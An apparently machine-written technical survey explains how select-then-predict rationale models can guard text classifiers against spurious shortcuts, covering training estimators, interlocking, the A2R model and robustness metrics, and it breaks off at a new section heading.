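# Rationale selection as protection against shortcuts in text classification

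## What are shortcuts, and why might selecting sentences first avoid them?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as spam or not spam, true claim or false claim, or a rating from one to five stars. Almost all current classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect texts with known labels, and training adjusts the program to match those labels as often as possible. Anything in the text that improves the match can influence the output, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

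One proposed remedy uses two components. The first selects a small part of the text, perhaps a single sentence, and the second predicts the label from that part alone. Researchers call the selected part a rationale, and it consists of words copied from the input. Misleading text outside the rationale should not affect the prediction.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Where someone writes a restaurant review has nothing to do with how good the meal was. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) built a dataset where the two appear related, by adding a sentence like "I wrote this review in Tokyo" to the start of Yelp reviews. The sentence named either a city or a country, and the rating determined how likely each was. At the strongest setting, the sentence named a city in every one-star review, 75% of two-star reviews, 50% of three-star reviews, 25% of four-star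 reviews and no five-star reviews. If the five ratings are equally common, 40% of reviews that open with a city have one star, compared with 20% of all reviews.

A link of this kind is a spurious correlation: it holds in the training data but is no part of the task. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write down the statistical half of the definition. A label $y$ and an attribute $a$ of the text form such a pair when

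$$P_{\text{train}}(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P_{\text{train}}(Y=y).$$

Here the inequality compares 40% with 20%. But it also holds for the word "delicious", which is a good reason to predict a high rating. Deciding that the city names are spurious requires a judgment about what the task is, which no statistic can supply.

A correlation in the data also does not show that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava give the example of the word "never" in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of a "contradiction" label are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. To test whether a classifier relies on such a pattern, they had a language model remove it from a text while preserving the meaning, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten candidate patterns, BERT (a widely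 used language model from 2018) relied on nine and the closely related RoBERTa on six, though both had trained on the same data.

A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a model relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its standard sense of a decision rule that performs well on ordinary benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. The rule fails when the feature no longer predicts the label. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate Tokyo with negative reviews marks down a glowing review from a customer there.

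Zhou and colleagues planted their city names on purpose, but such links also arise unintentionally. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) separates three mechanisms, any of which could have produced the Tokyo sentence. Business travelers might both complain more and mention the city they are in, so that a hidden common cause produces the low rating and the city name (confounding). Whoever collected the reviews might have kept mostly the bad ones from cities (selection bias). Or the website might ask only unhappy customers where they are, so that the rating causes the city name to appear in the text (a label-generated feature).

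### Selecting before predicting

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design that most later work builds on. They wanted predictions to be interpretable, because a doctor who acts on a neural network's prediction should be able to see what it is based on. They split the classifier into a selector (which they called the generator) that chooses words from the input, and a predictor (their encoder) that receives only those words. The chosen words, called the rationale, must be short and must be enough to give nearly the same prediction as the full text. Both components learn together from the classification labels, without being shown which words to choose, and with a penalty on long or scattered selections.

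Lei and colleagues tested the selector on beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and palate separately. For appearance, 96% of the selected words fell inside sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that chose words by attention weight. Ratings for different aspects of the same beer are correlated (63.5% on average), and Lei and colleagues expected this to confuse the model, so for each aspect they first chose a subset of reviews in which the correlation was weaker. The selector's good results therefore come from data from which they had already removed much of the most obvious spurious correlation.

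The idea that selection might also protect a classifier came later. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, suggested that the selector could shield the predictor from distracting text. The appeal rests on a property that *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls certification of exclusion: unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. In symbols, let the text $X$ consist of $T$ sentences, and let the selector output a mask $M$ with a 0 or a 1 for each of them. The predictor $f$ then computes

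$$\hat{y} = f(M \circ X),$$

where $M \circ X$ is the text with every sentence marked 0 blanked out. Rewrite the blanked sentences in any way that leaves the mask as it was, and $\hat{y}$ cannot change. This follows from the wiring and needs no experiment.

Suppose the Tokyo review continues: "The broth was superb and the staff were kind. We came on a Tuesday." The customer gave five stars. In a full-context model, an ordinary classifier that reads the whole input, the opening sentence lowers the predicted rating and the praise for the broth raises it. If a selector passes on only the sentence about the broth and staff, the predictor receives the same words whether the review opened with Tokyo, with Austria or with nothing, so it outputs the same rating. If the selector drops these openings from the start of training, the predictor never receives a city name and cannot learn the link. *Adversarial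 Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes this use of selection as data cleaning, in which the rationales and their labels form a new dataset without the harmful material.

This protection depends on the selector dropping the Tokyo sentence. The selector reads the entire review and learns from the same data as any other classifier, and in that data city names do help to predict the rating. Nothing in the architecture makes it favor the sentence about the broth. If it picks the Tokyo sentence instead, the predictor never sees the broth sentence and has only the shortcut to go on, which leaves it worse off than the full-context model. Chen and colleagues inserted misleading sentences into passages for a fact-checking task. One of their select-then-predict models was right 91.1% of the time when it selected the true evidence and skipped the inserted sentence, and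 73.6% of the time when it selected the inserted sentence and skipped the true evidence.

The guarantee also covers only the direct route from text to predictor. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a toy case in which the selector passes on the first word of a text whenever the label is 0 and the last word whenever it is 1. The predictor can then infer the label from the word's position, even if the word itself is meaningless. A selector could likewise choose which sentence to pass on according to whether "Tokyo" appears in the text, so that the city name determines the prediction without ever reaching the predictor. A cue that runs through the whole text, such as a formal style, is in every sentence the selector might choose. Selection does keep the excluded words from the predictor, but whether this protects against shortcuts depends on how the selector learns.

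### Explanations that exclude nothing

Several other techniques also produce highlighted text or a stated reason, and they are easy to confuse with rationale selection. Attention is the most similar. Many neural networks compute a weight for each word and combine the words' internal representations in proportion to those weights, so a display of the weights looks much like a rationale.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights show what a prediction depends on. For one negative movie review, Jain and Wallace constructed a second set of weights that concentrated on entirely different words, and the output stayed at 0.01. Across their tasks, the weights of a standard recurrent network agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) argues that for some datasets, alternative weights are poor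 evidence against attention as an explanation, because a fixed attention distribution performs as well as the learned one. It also found that the learned weights were useful when transplanted into a simpler model.

The outcome of that dispute hardly matters for protection against shortcuts, though, because "Tokyo" can influence the output even with a low weight. In a recurrent network, it can do so even with a weight of zero, because the network mixes information from neighboring words into each word's representation before the weights apply. A select-then-predict model blanks out the unselected text before the predictor processes anything.

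After-the-fact attribution methods are even further from selecting sentences first. They estimate how much each word contributed to the output of a trained model that reads the full text. Zhou and colleagues applied one such method, SHAP, to a BERT classifier trained on the Yelp reviews with planted openings. They found that country names pushed predictions toward five stars and city names pushed them toward one star, as in the training data. Attribution can help find a shortcut in this way, but it doesn't stop the classifier from using it.

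A language model can also explain its answer in its own words. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, began multiple-choice questions with a claim that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%. Such explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they help other models predict what the explaining model will do on related questions, correcting roughly a third of the wrong predictions in the best cases, though it also documents some badly misleading explanations. But these explanations don't restrict which parts of the input the model uses, because it has the whole input when it answers.

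### How to measure the protection

Accuracy, the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly, can be misleadingly high when one label dominates. If 90% of reviews are positive, a program that always answers "positive" scores 90%. Researchers therefore often report macro F1 as well. For each label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (what share of the texts given that label should have it) and recall (what share of the texts that should have the label are given it). Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels. The program that always answers "positive" gets an F1 of 0.95 on the positive label and 0 on the negative, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

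Neither score reveals a shortcut if the test data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Zhou and colleagues therefore build a second test set, the anti-test set, which reverses the correlation, so that every five-star review opens with a city and no one-star review does. The robustness gap is the score on the normal test set minus the score on the anti-test set. With the planted openings, BERT's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 38.1%, a gap of 26.9 points. The test sets used cities and countries that had not occurred in training, so BERT must have learned the difference between the two categories and not just a list of names. Chen and colleagues insert text only at test time and compute a similar gap by subtracting the score on the altered inputs from the score on the originals.

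A small gap looks like success, and sometimes it is. It can also come from a model that has learned very little. Here are four invented classifiers for the five-star task, again with equally common ratings:

| Invented classifier | Normal test accuracy | Anti-test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, leans partly on city names | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| Selects one sentence, often an uninformative one | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
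| Always answers "three stars" | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Ignores city names and judges the food well | 74% | 74% | 0 points |

If the models were ranked by gap alone, the program that always answers "three stars" would tie for first place. The full-context model in the top row has by far the largest gap, yet it beats the one-sentence selector on both test sets, and therefore on any mixture of the two. Zhou and colleagues' results include a real example. With the city and country openings, a select-then-predict model called A2R had a macro F1 of 0.505 on the normal test set and 0.501 on the anti-test set, a gap of only 0.004. The language model Llama3-8B had a larger gap, 0.018, but scored higher on both sets, with 0.689 and 0.671.

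The bottom row of the table helps readers avoid the opposite mistake. That classifier scores six points lower than the top one on the normal test set, as it should, because city names do help there. Grunenwald and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained classifiers to discard unstable features. Accuracy on ordinary validation data fell by 2.2 to 11.7 points, while accuracy with the shortcut reversed rose in all nine of their set-ups. The anti-test score is probably the best single number to look at, alongside the normal score, but it covers only the shortcut that somebody thought to reverse.

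When a model selects its evidence, researchers can also check the selection itself. If human annotators have marked the text that supports the label (the gold rationale), researchers can measure its overlap with the model's rationale, using either an F1 score or intersection over union, which is the number of sentences in both rationales divided by the number in either. If the experimenters inserted misleading text, they can compute the attack capture rate, the share of that text that the selector includes. Suppose the annotators mark sentences two and three of a review, sentence one is the planted Tokyo opening, and the selector picks sentences one and two. The F1 score is 0.5, the intersection over union is one third, and the attack capture rate is 100%.

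A selector can improve on one kind of measure while getting worse on the other. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, Chen and colleagues trained a model with and without human rationales as guidance. Guidance raised the overlap with the gold rationales from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the attack capture rate from 35.8% to 58.7%. The guided selector found more of the evidence but also selected more of the attack text. A low capture rate doesn't prove that a selector is good either. A selector that always chooses "We came on a Tuesday" never captures the Tokyo sentence, but it gives its predictor nothing to work with.

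## How does a classifier learn to select its own evidence?

A select-then-predict model usually learns from labels alone, so training can score a selection only by whether the predictor gets the label right from it. Training is difficult because selecting is a yes/no decision, which ordinary neural network training can't adjust, and because the selector and predictor can converge on a poor selection together.

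### What the selector optimizes

With the text $X$ and the mask $M$ as before, the rationale is $Z = M \circ X$. Most models look for the rationale that is most informative about the label $Y$. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, write this maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion as

$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} I(Y; Z) \quad \text{subject to } Z = M \circ X,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of permitted masks. The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ equals $H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the label before reading the rationale minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally common labels, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. A sentence that points to the right label 90% of the time, whichever label that is, leaves 0.47 bits, so its mutual information with the label is 0.53 bits.

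The limit on permitted masks is essential. A whole text is always at least as informative as any part of it, so without a limit the selector could simply keep everything. Lei and colleagues impose the limit through their penalty on long or scattered selections:

$$\Omega(M) = \lambda_1 \sum_t M_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |M_t - M_{t-1}|.$$

The first term counts the selected words, and the second counts the switches between selected and unselected text. In a five-word text, the masks 01100 and 01010 both select two words, but the first has two switches and the second has four. Chang and colleagues describe a similar penalty that pulls the selected share toward a preset level, and warn that it needs careful tuning. Their alternative is a hard rule in which the selector scores every position and passes on one chunk of fixed length, starting at the highest-scoring position.

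Nobody can compute the mutual information between a label and free text directly, so training uses the prediction loss instead. Selector and predictor together minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(Y, f(M \circ X; \theta)\right)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the predictor's weights and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the predictor gives the correct label a high probability. For any given selector, the lowest loss that a sufficiently powerful predictor can reach is $H(Y \mid Z)$. Minimizing the loss then amounts to maximizing the mutual information, provided that the predictor really is at its best for every selection that the selector might try. In practice it usually isn't, and this is where interlocking comes from.

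### Getting a gradient through a yes/no choice

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. If a selector keeps every sentence with a score above 0.5, raising a sentence's score from 0.30 to 0.31 does not change the loss, because the predictor still receives the same text. The gradient of such a hard decision is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, as Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) explain in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*.

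The usual solution is to make the selection random during training. The selector outputs probabilities, and the program draws a mask from them. The average loss over all possible masks changes smoothly with the probabilities, so it has a gradient. But computing that average exactly is infeasible when selecting individual words. Beer reviews in Lei and colleagues' data average 145 words, and a review of that length has more than $10^{43}$ possible masks.

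Lei and colleagues instead estimated the gradient from a few sampled masks, using the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(M)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(M)\, \nabla \log p(M \mid X)\right].$$

This is a policy gradient, also known as REINFORCE or the score function estimator. It makes masks with a low loss more likely relative to masks with a high loss. For a single yes/no unit, Bengio and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate $(h - p)L$ is correct on average, where $h$ is the sampled decision (1 or 0), $p$ is the probability of drawing a 1, and $L$ is the resulting loss.

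Suppose $p$ is 0.5, and the loss is 1 with the sentence and 2 without it. Drawing the sentence gives an estimate of $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, and omitting it gives $-0.5 \times 2 = -1$. The average is −0.25, which is the true gradient, so over many draws training makes the sentence more likely. But the half of the draws that include the sentence give an estimate with the wrong sign. If the average loss of 1.5 is first subtracted from each loss, both draws give exactly −0.25. Practical versions often subtract a running average for this reason. Even so, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance of policy gradients grows with the number of decisions, which makes long word masks especially difficult to train.

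Their alternative, Gumbel-softmax, replaces the hard choice with a soft one during training. To choose one sentence out of $T$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the program adds random noise $g_i$ from a Gumbel distribution to each $\log p_i$. Taking the sentence with the largest sum would be an exact random draw. Gumbel-softmax instead turns the sums into fractional weights:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}.$$

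Because the noise doesn't depend on the network's weights, ordinary gradients can pass through this formula. The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the result is to choosing a single sentence. If three sentences have sums of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first a weight above 0.999. Low temperatures make the gradients noisy, so Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

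Soft weights weaken protection against shortcuts because they exclude nothing during training. With weights of 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, the predictor receives a scaled-down copy of every sentence. The straight-through method restores the hard choice by giving the predictor only the selected sentence, but it trains with the gradient of the soft weights, as if they had produced the result. This gradient is biased because it belongs to a slightly different computation from the one that took place. In the Gumbel version, a smaller temperature lowers the bias but raises the variance (*Beyond ReinMax*, 2026).

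The best estimator seems to depend on the task. Jang and colleagues trained networks to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. With multi-way random units, the error was 73.1 for policy gradients, 59.0 for Gumbel-softmax and 59.7 for its straight-through version. *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) trained word selectors on text with five random starts each. On IMDB movie reviews, policy gradients reached an average macro F1 of 0.84 and Gumbel-softmax 0.74, but on hotel reviews they reached 0.66 and 0.83. Both kinds of selector also tended to collapse into selecting everything or nothing, so Guerreiro and Martins had to fix the rationale's length at test time by keeping only the highest-scoring words.

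### Words or sentences

Lei and colleagues selected single words, while several later models select whole sentences. Chen and colleagues test both, selecting sentences for fact-checking and question answering and words for beer and hotel reviews. Choosing one sentence from a ten-sentence review is a far smaller search than choosing among 145 words. Whole sentences are also readable without a penalty on scattered selections.

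However, a whole sentence can contain a shortcut as well as evidence. If a customer writes "The broth in Tokyo was superb", a sentence selector has to keep the city name or lose the praise. A word selector could leave out "Tokyo", but it could also select only "Tokyo", or drop the "not" from "not superb".

Requiring a word selector to take one continuous span is a compromise that can make classification worse. When Guerreiro and Martins added this rule to a selector trained with policy gradients, macro F1 on IMDB fell from 0.84 to 0.65. On beer reviews, the same rule raised the overlap with human annotations from 0.19 to 0.35. Part of that rise may be only because the annotations mark whole sentences.

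### Setting the length of the rationale

A length penalty like Lei and colleagues' discourages selection without saying how much text the selector should keep. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, let the developer set a target share. They start from the information bottleneck, a general principle for compressing data: keep as little information about the input as possible while keeping what predicts the output. For a mask over sentences, their loss becomes

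$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[-\log q(Y \mid M \circ X)\right] + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\left[p(M_j \mid X)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(\rho)\right].$$

The first term is the usual prediction loss, with $q$ as the predictor's probability for the correct label. The second penalizes differences between each sentence's selection probability and a target rate $\rho$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the penalty is 0 for a selection probability of 0.2, 0.22 for certain exclusion and 1.61 for certain selection, each multiplied by $\beta$. Training therefore moves a selection probability close to 0 or 1 only if this lowers the prediction loss enough to offset the penalty.

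The selector and predictor are two BERT models. Paranjape and colleagues trained them with Gumbel-softmax because they found policy gradients unstable. At test time, the model keeps the top-scoring share $\rho$ of the sentences. The predictor masks the remaining sentences in every layer, so information from them can't reach the selected ones.

The target rate works as intended. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the target was 20% of sentences. The bottleneck model selected 22% on average, while a model with a modified length penalty selected 4%. The bottleneck model also predicted slightly better than the length-penalty model on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, with an F1 of 84.7 compared with 83.3. A full-context model scored 89.5.

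Most of the remaining gap seems to come from selecting the wrong sentences rather than from leaving out the rest of the text. When Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested a predictor on the human-selected sentences alone, it scored 91.8 on FEVER and 85.9 on BoolQ, where the full-context model scored 65.6. With human annotations for a quarter of the training texts, the FEVER score of the model that selects its own sentences rose to 88.8.

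The name "information bottleneck" suggests more protection against shortcuts than the formula provides. The KL term depends on how likely the selector is to pick each sentence, not on what the sentence says. Selecting "I wrote this review in Tokyo" therefore carries the same penalty as selecting "The broth was superb" with the same probability.

Guerreiro and Martins took a different route and removed the random draw altogether. Their model, also called SPECTRA, gives each word a score $s_i$ and looks for the mask $z$ with the highest value of

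$$\sum_i s_i z_i + \sum_i r_i z_i z_{i+1}, \qquad r_i \geq 0,$$

while keeping the number of selected words within a budget. The second sum is a bonus for choosing neighbors. To make this trainable, SPECTRA allows values between 0 and 1 and subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$. Take three words with scores of 1.4, 0.6 and −0.3, no bonus and a budget of one word. The solution is 0.9, 0.1 and exactly 0. A small change in the scores shifts the first two values slightly, so ordinary gradients exist, and the third word is completely excluded.

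This made training more repeatable. On hotel reviews, SPECTRA's macro F1 ranged from 0.90 to 0.92 over five random starts, while the score for policy gradients with a continuous span ranged from 0.34 to 0.72. On beer reviews, SPECTRA's overlap with human annotations averaged 0.61. HardKuma, a model that samples its masks from a continuous distribution with exact zeros and ones, averaged 0.37, with individual runs ranging from 0 to 0.90. HardKuma had the higher overlap on hotel reviews, at 0.52 compared with 0.37 for SPECTRA.

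Stable training didn't remove a known shortcut, though. Guerreiro and Martins also built a version that aligns words between two sentences, trained it on MNLI, and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with heavy word overlap. When the second sentence didn't follow from the first, the model was right in about 1% of cases or fewer. After they added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, it was right almost every time. The alignments stayed much the same, so the change was in how the model used them after selection.

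### Interlocking

Better gradients also do not fix a deeper training problem. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* illustrates it with a text of two sentences, $X_1$ and $X_2$, of which $X_1$ is more informative. Suppose the selector picks $X_2$ every time early in training. The predictor then learns to classify from $X_2$ and is not trained on $X_1$. If the selector later picks $X_1$, the predictor does badly and the loss pushes the selector back to $X_2$, so the two components keep each other locked into the worse choice.

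The paper presents this as a game in which both components receive the same payoff, the negative of the loss:

| | Predictor fitted to $X_1$ | Predictor fitted to $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks $X_1$ | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks $X_2$ | −20 | −2 |

The best outcome is −1, at the top left. But from the bottom right, changing only the selector leads to −10, and changing only the predictor leads to −20. Both corners are Nash equilibria, states in which neither side gains by changing on its own.

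A theorem in the same paper traces the trap to the shape of the loss. Let $\pi$ be the selection policy, which gives the probability of selecting each sentence in each text. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss $\mathcal{L}(\pi, \theta)$ is a weighted average of the losses for the individual sentences, so it is linear in $\pi$. Now let $\mathcal{L}^*(\pi)$ be the loss with the best possible predictor for that policy. If a policy mixes two others, $\pi^{(1)}$ and $\pi^{(2)}$, a single predictor has to handle both kinds of selection, and it can't beat two predictors that each specialize in one. Hence

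$$\mathcal{L}^*\left(\beta \pi^{(1)} + (1-\beta)\pi^{(2)}\right) \geq \beta \mathcal{L}^*\left(\pi^{(1)}\right) + (1-\beta)\mathcal{L}^*\left(\pi^{(2)}\right),$$

for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. This says that $\mathcal{L}^*$ is concave in the policy: it bulges upward between the extremes, so low points tend to lie at the corners, where the selector always makes the same choice.

Using the numbers in the table, suppose the selector picks $X_1$ with probability $p$ and the predictor can be fitted to only one of the two sentences. The lowest achievable loss is then the smaller of $20 - 19p$ and $2 + 8p$. It rises from 2 at $p = 0$ to about 7.3 at $p = 2/3$, then falls to 1 at $p = 1$. Gradient descent that starts with $p$ below $2/3$ therefore moves $p$ back to 0. Even a perfect gradient estimator would follow the same slope, with less noise. SPECTRA has the same problem, because its predictor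 isn't trained on text with a weight of exactly zero.

### A2R

The remedy in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* is a model called A2R, short for attention-to-rationale. Attention gives every sentence some weight, so a predictor that uses attention can go on learning from $X_1$ even while $X_2$ has most of the weight. A2R adds such a predictor during training:

1. The selector reads the text and outputs one set of attention weights $\alpha(X)$, which sum to one.
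2. An attention-based predictor $f_a$ reads the whole text and uses these weights to combine its representations of the parts.
3. The same weights also determine a hard mask. In the basic version the program draws one sentence at random with these probabilities, and in the general version it keeps a preset percentage of the text with the largest weights.
4. A rationale-based predictor $f_r$ receives only the text that the mask lets through.

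Both predictors output probabilities for the labels, and training minimizes two losses:

$$\min_{\theta_r}\; \mathcal{L}_r + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{JS} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\pi,\, \theta_a}\; \mathcal{L}_a + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{JS}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_r$ and $\mathcal{L}_a$ are the prediction losses of the rationale-based and the attention-based predictor, with weights $\theta_r$ and $\theta_a$. The term $\mathcal{L}_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictors' outputs, which is zero when the outputs are identical and grows as they become more different.

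The first loss trains only the rationale-based predictor. The second trains the selector and the attention-based predictor, and the selector receives no gradient from the rationale-based predictor. This avoids the noisy policy gradient that a hard mask would require. The Jensen-Shannon term still ties the selector to the rationale, because it penalizes attention weights that lead to a different prediction from the one based on the selected text. At inference, the model uses only the selector and the rationale-based predictor, so the exclusion guarantee holds as in any other select-then-predict model.

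The theoretical support for A2R is weaker than the theorem about interlocking. The attention loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys where training can get stuck, but only under assumptions that are hard to check in practice. The paper also proves convexity for a special case, in which the predictor is powerful enough to reach the lowest possible loss and no two words or sentences have vectors pointing in the same direction. In that case, the predictor can recover the entire text from any set of positive weights, so all such weights give the same loss. Training on the attention loss then can't get stuck, but it doesn't favor the better sentence either, so the Jensen-Shannon term has to do that.

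A2R also weakens the idea that selection cleans the data. The attention-based predictor reads the Tokyo opening throughout training, and the Jensen-Shannon term pulls the rationale-based predictor's output toward the attention-based predictor's. In the paper's implementation, the two predictors also share the recurrent network that encodes the text.

### What A2R does on beer reviews

The paper tested A2R in an experiment called Beer-Skewed, which deliberately induced interlocking. The task was to predict whether a beer's aroma or palate rating was positive. The first sentence of a beer review is usually about appearance, and it contained the right evidence in at most 0.5% of the annotated test reviews. Before the main training, the predictor trained on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The comparison model was a reimplementation of Lei and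 colleagues' original design. In the table, "F1" is the overlap with the gold rationales, and "first" is how often the model selected the first sentence. All values are percentages.

| Aspect and skewed epochs | Original: accuracy | Original: F1 | Original: first | A2R: accuracy | A2R: F1 | A2R: first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 14.5 | 84.5 | 69.2 | 10.4 |
| Aroma, 15 | 80.4 | 49.3 | 31.2 | 81.8 | 51.7 | 35.7 |
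| Aroma, 20 | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
| Palate, 10 | 77.3 | 5.5 | 63.9 | 82.8 | 45.5 | 27.5 |
| Palate, 15 | 77.1 | 1.3 | 83.1 | 80.9 | 27.7 | 58.0 |
| Palate, 20 | 75.6 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 0.6 | 97.0 |

A2R escaped from bad starts that trapped the original model, most clearly on palate after 10 skewed epochs, but it also failed on palate after 20. To investigate, the experimenters set $\lambda$ to zero, which leaves the selector to learn from attention alone and should remove interlocking in theory. The model still selected the first sentence 97.3% of the time. They suggest that the pre-trained predictor had become so saturated that it passed back almost no gradient, which is plausible, though the test doesn't confirm it. Whatever the cause, a loss that is convex in theory doesn't guarantee escape from a bad enough start.

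On palate after 20 epochs, the original model chose the first sentence every time and was still right 75.6% of the time, because beers that look good also tend to get good ratings for palate. Anyone who checked only accuracy would see a mediocre classifier and could easily miss that it was reading about appearance instead of palate.

With ordinary training, the differences are smaller. Each cell here gives accuracy, then F1 against the gold rationales:

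| Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 85.7 / 72.8 | 84.2 / 65.9 | 83.8 / 51.0 |
| HardKuma | 86.0 / 71.5 | 85.7 / 68.1 | 84.4 / 46.7 |
| A2R | 86.3 / 72.9 | 84.9 / 70.0 | 84.0 / 58.0 |

A2R's overlap was 4.1 points higher than the original design's on aroma, 7.0 points higher on palate, and barely higher on appearance. This fits how the original model trained. On aroma and palate, it picked sentences about the overall impression for more than 20% of reviews during the first seven epochs, while on appearance the experimenters saw no severe interlocking. A2R improved accuracy by less than one point on every aspect, and HardKuma was slightly more accurate than A2R on aroma and palate.

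In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) argue that earlier fixes reduce interlocking but don't eliminate it. Their model, GenSPP, trains the selector and predictor separately and uses a genetic search, which varies candidate solutions and keeps the best. They report better results than several competitors on one synthetic and one real benchmark.

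All of these methods try to make training reach the selection that best predicts the label, but none of them checks whether that selection is relevant to the task. In the two-sentence game, $X_1$ is the better choice only because it is more informative. Suppose $X_1$ is the Tokyo sentence and $X_2$ is the broth sentence, in a dataset where city names predict the rating more reliably than remarks about food. Interlocking might then keep the selector on the broth sentence by accident, and A2R would make it easier to switch to the Tokyo sentence. A2R corrects a training failure but cannot identify causes. It should help against a shortcut when the real evidence is more informative, as in the paper's companion experiment with planted punctuation, but not when the shortcut is more informative.

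## Why can the selector pick the shortcut itself?

Under the MMI criterion, the best rationale is the sentence that best predicts the label, even if that sentence is a shortcut. The selector can also create a misleading correlation in data that had none, and it can base its choice of rationale on a cue without including that cue in the rationale.

### Three sentences that predict equally well

Chang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of MMI with a review of a sour beer whose smell the reviewer rated positively. The review has a sentence on smell (earthy aromas, grass, lemon peel), one on palate (similar to the aroma, with sourness and citrus) and one on the overall impression (funky, earthy and crisp). All three suggest a positive smell rating, but only the first is about smell.

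Their toy model turns the sentences into binary variables, where 1 means favorable. The label $Y$ is 1 if the smell rating is positive.

- $X_1$, the smell sentence, is the cause. It is 1 in half of all reviews, and the label matches it with probability 0.9.
- $X_2$, the overall impression, is an effect. The smell rating influences it, and it matches the label with probability 0.9.
- $X_3$, the palate sentence, is a correlate with no direct connection to the label. It takes the shared value of $X_1$ and $X_2$ when they agree, and is a coin flip when they differ.

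The two labels are equally common, so Bayes' rule gives the same 0.9 when predicting the label from the overall impression:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X_2=1) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

For the palate sentence, consider only the reviews with a positive smell rating. The smell sentence and the overall impression are both favorable in 81% of them and differ in 18%, so

$$P(X_3=1 \mid Y=1) = 0.81 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.18 = 0.9,$$

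and Bayes' rule again gives 0.9 in the other direction. Each sentence therefore predicts the label with 90% accuracy and shares 0.53 bits of information with it. MMI has no reason to favor the smell sentence. Chang and colleagues need data from a second environment to break the tie.

The tie is a mild case, because an effect can easily predict the label better than a cause does. If the overall impression matched the label 95% of the time, its mutual information with the label would be 0.71 bits, and MMI would select it over the smell sentence. Allowing a longer rationale doesn't solve this. With the original numbers and room for two sentences, the best pair is the smell sentence and the overall impression, which together provide 0.74 bits. The selector would then include the real evidence, but also a sentence that the smell rating doesn't depend on.

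Nothing else in the training corrects the choice, because text about the overall impression can also be short and sufficient. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a rationale may be ambiguous. Chang and colleagues point out that the overall impression may be an accurate answer for someone who only wants to know what the model relies on. But relying on it is a problem for protection against shortcuts, because the link between smell and overall impression can change. For example, a brewery's beers might smell unpleasant and taste excellent.

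*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* reports the same behavior on ordinary beer reviews. When Lei and colleagues' design was trained to predict the palate rating, it picked sentences about aroma for more than 20% of reviews during the first six epochs.

### A planted cue in the wrong sentence

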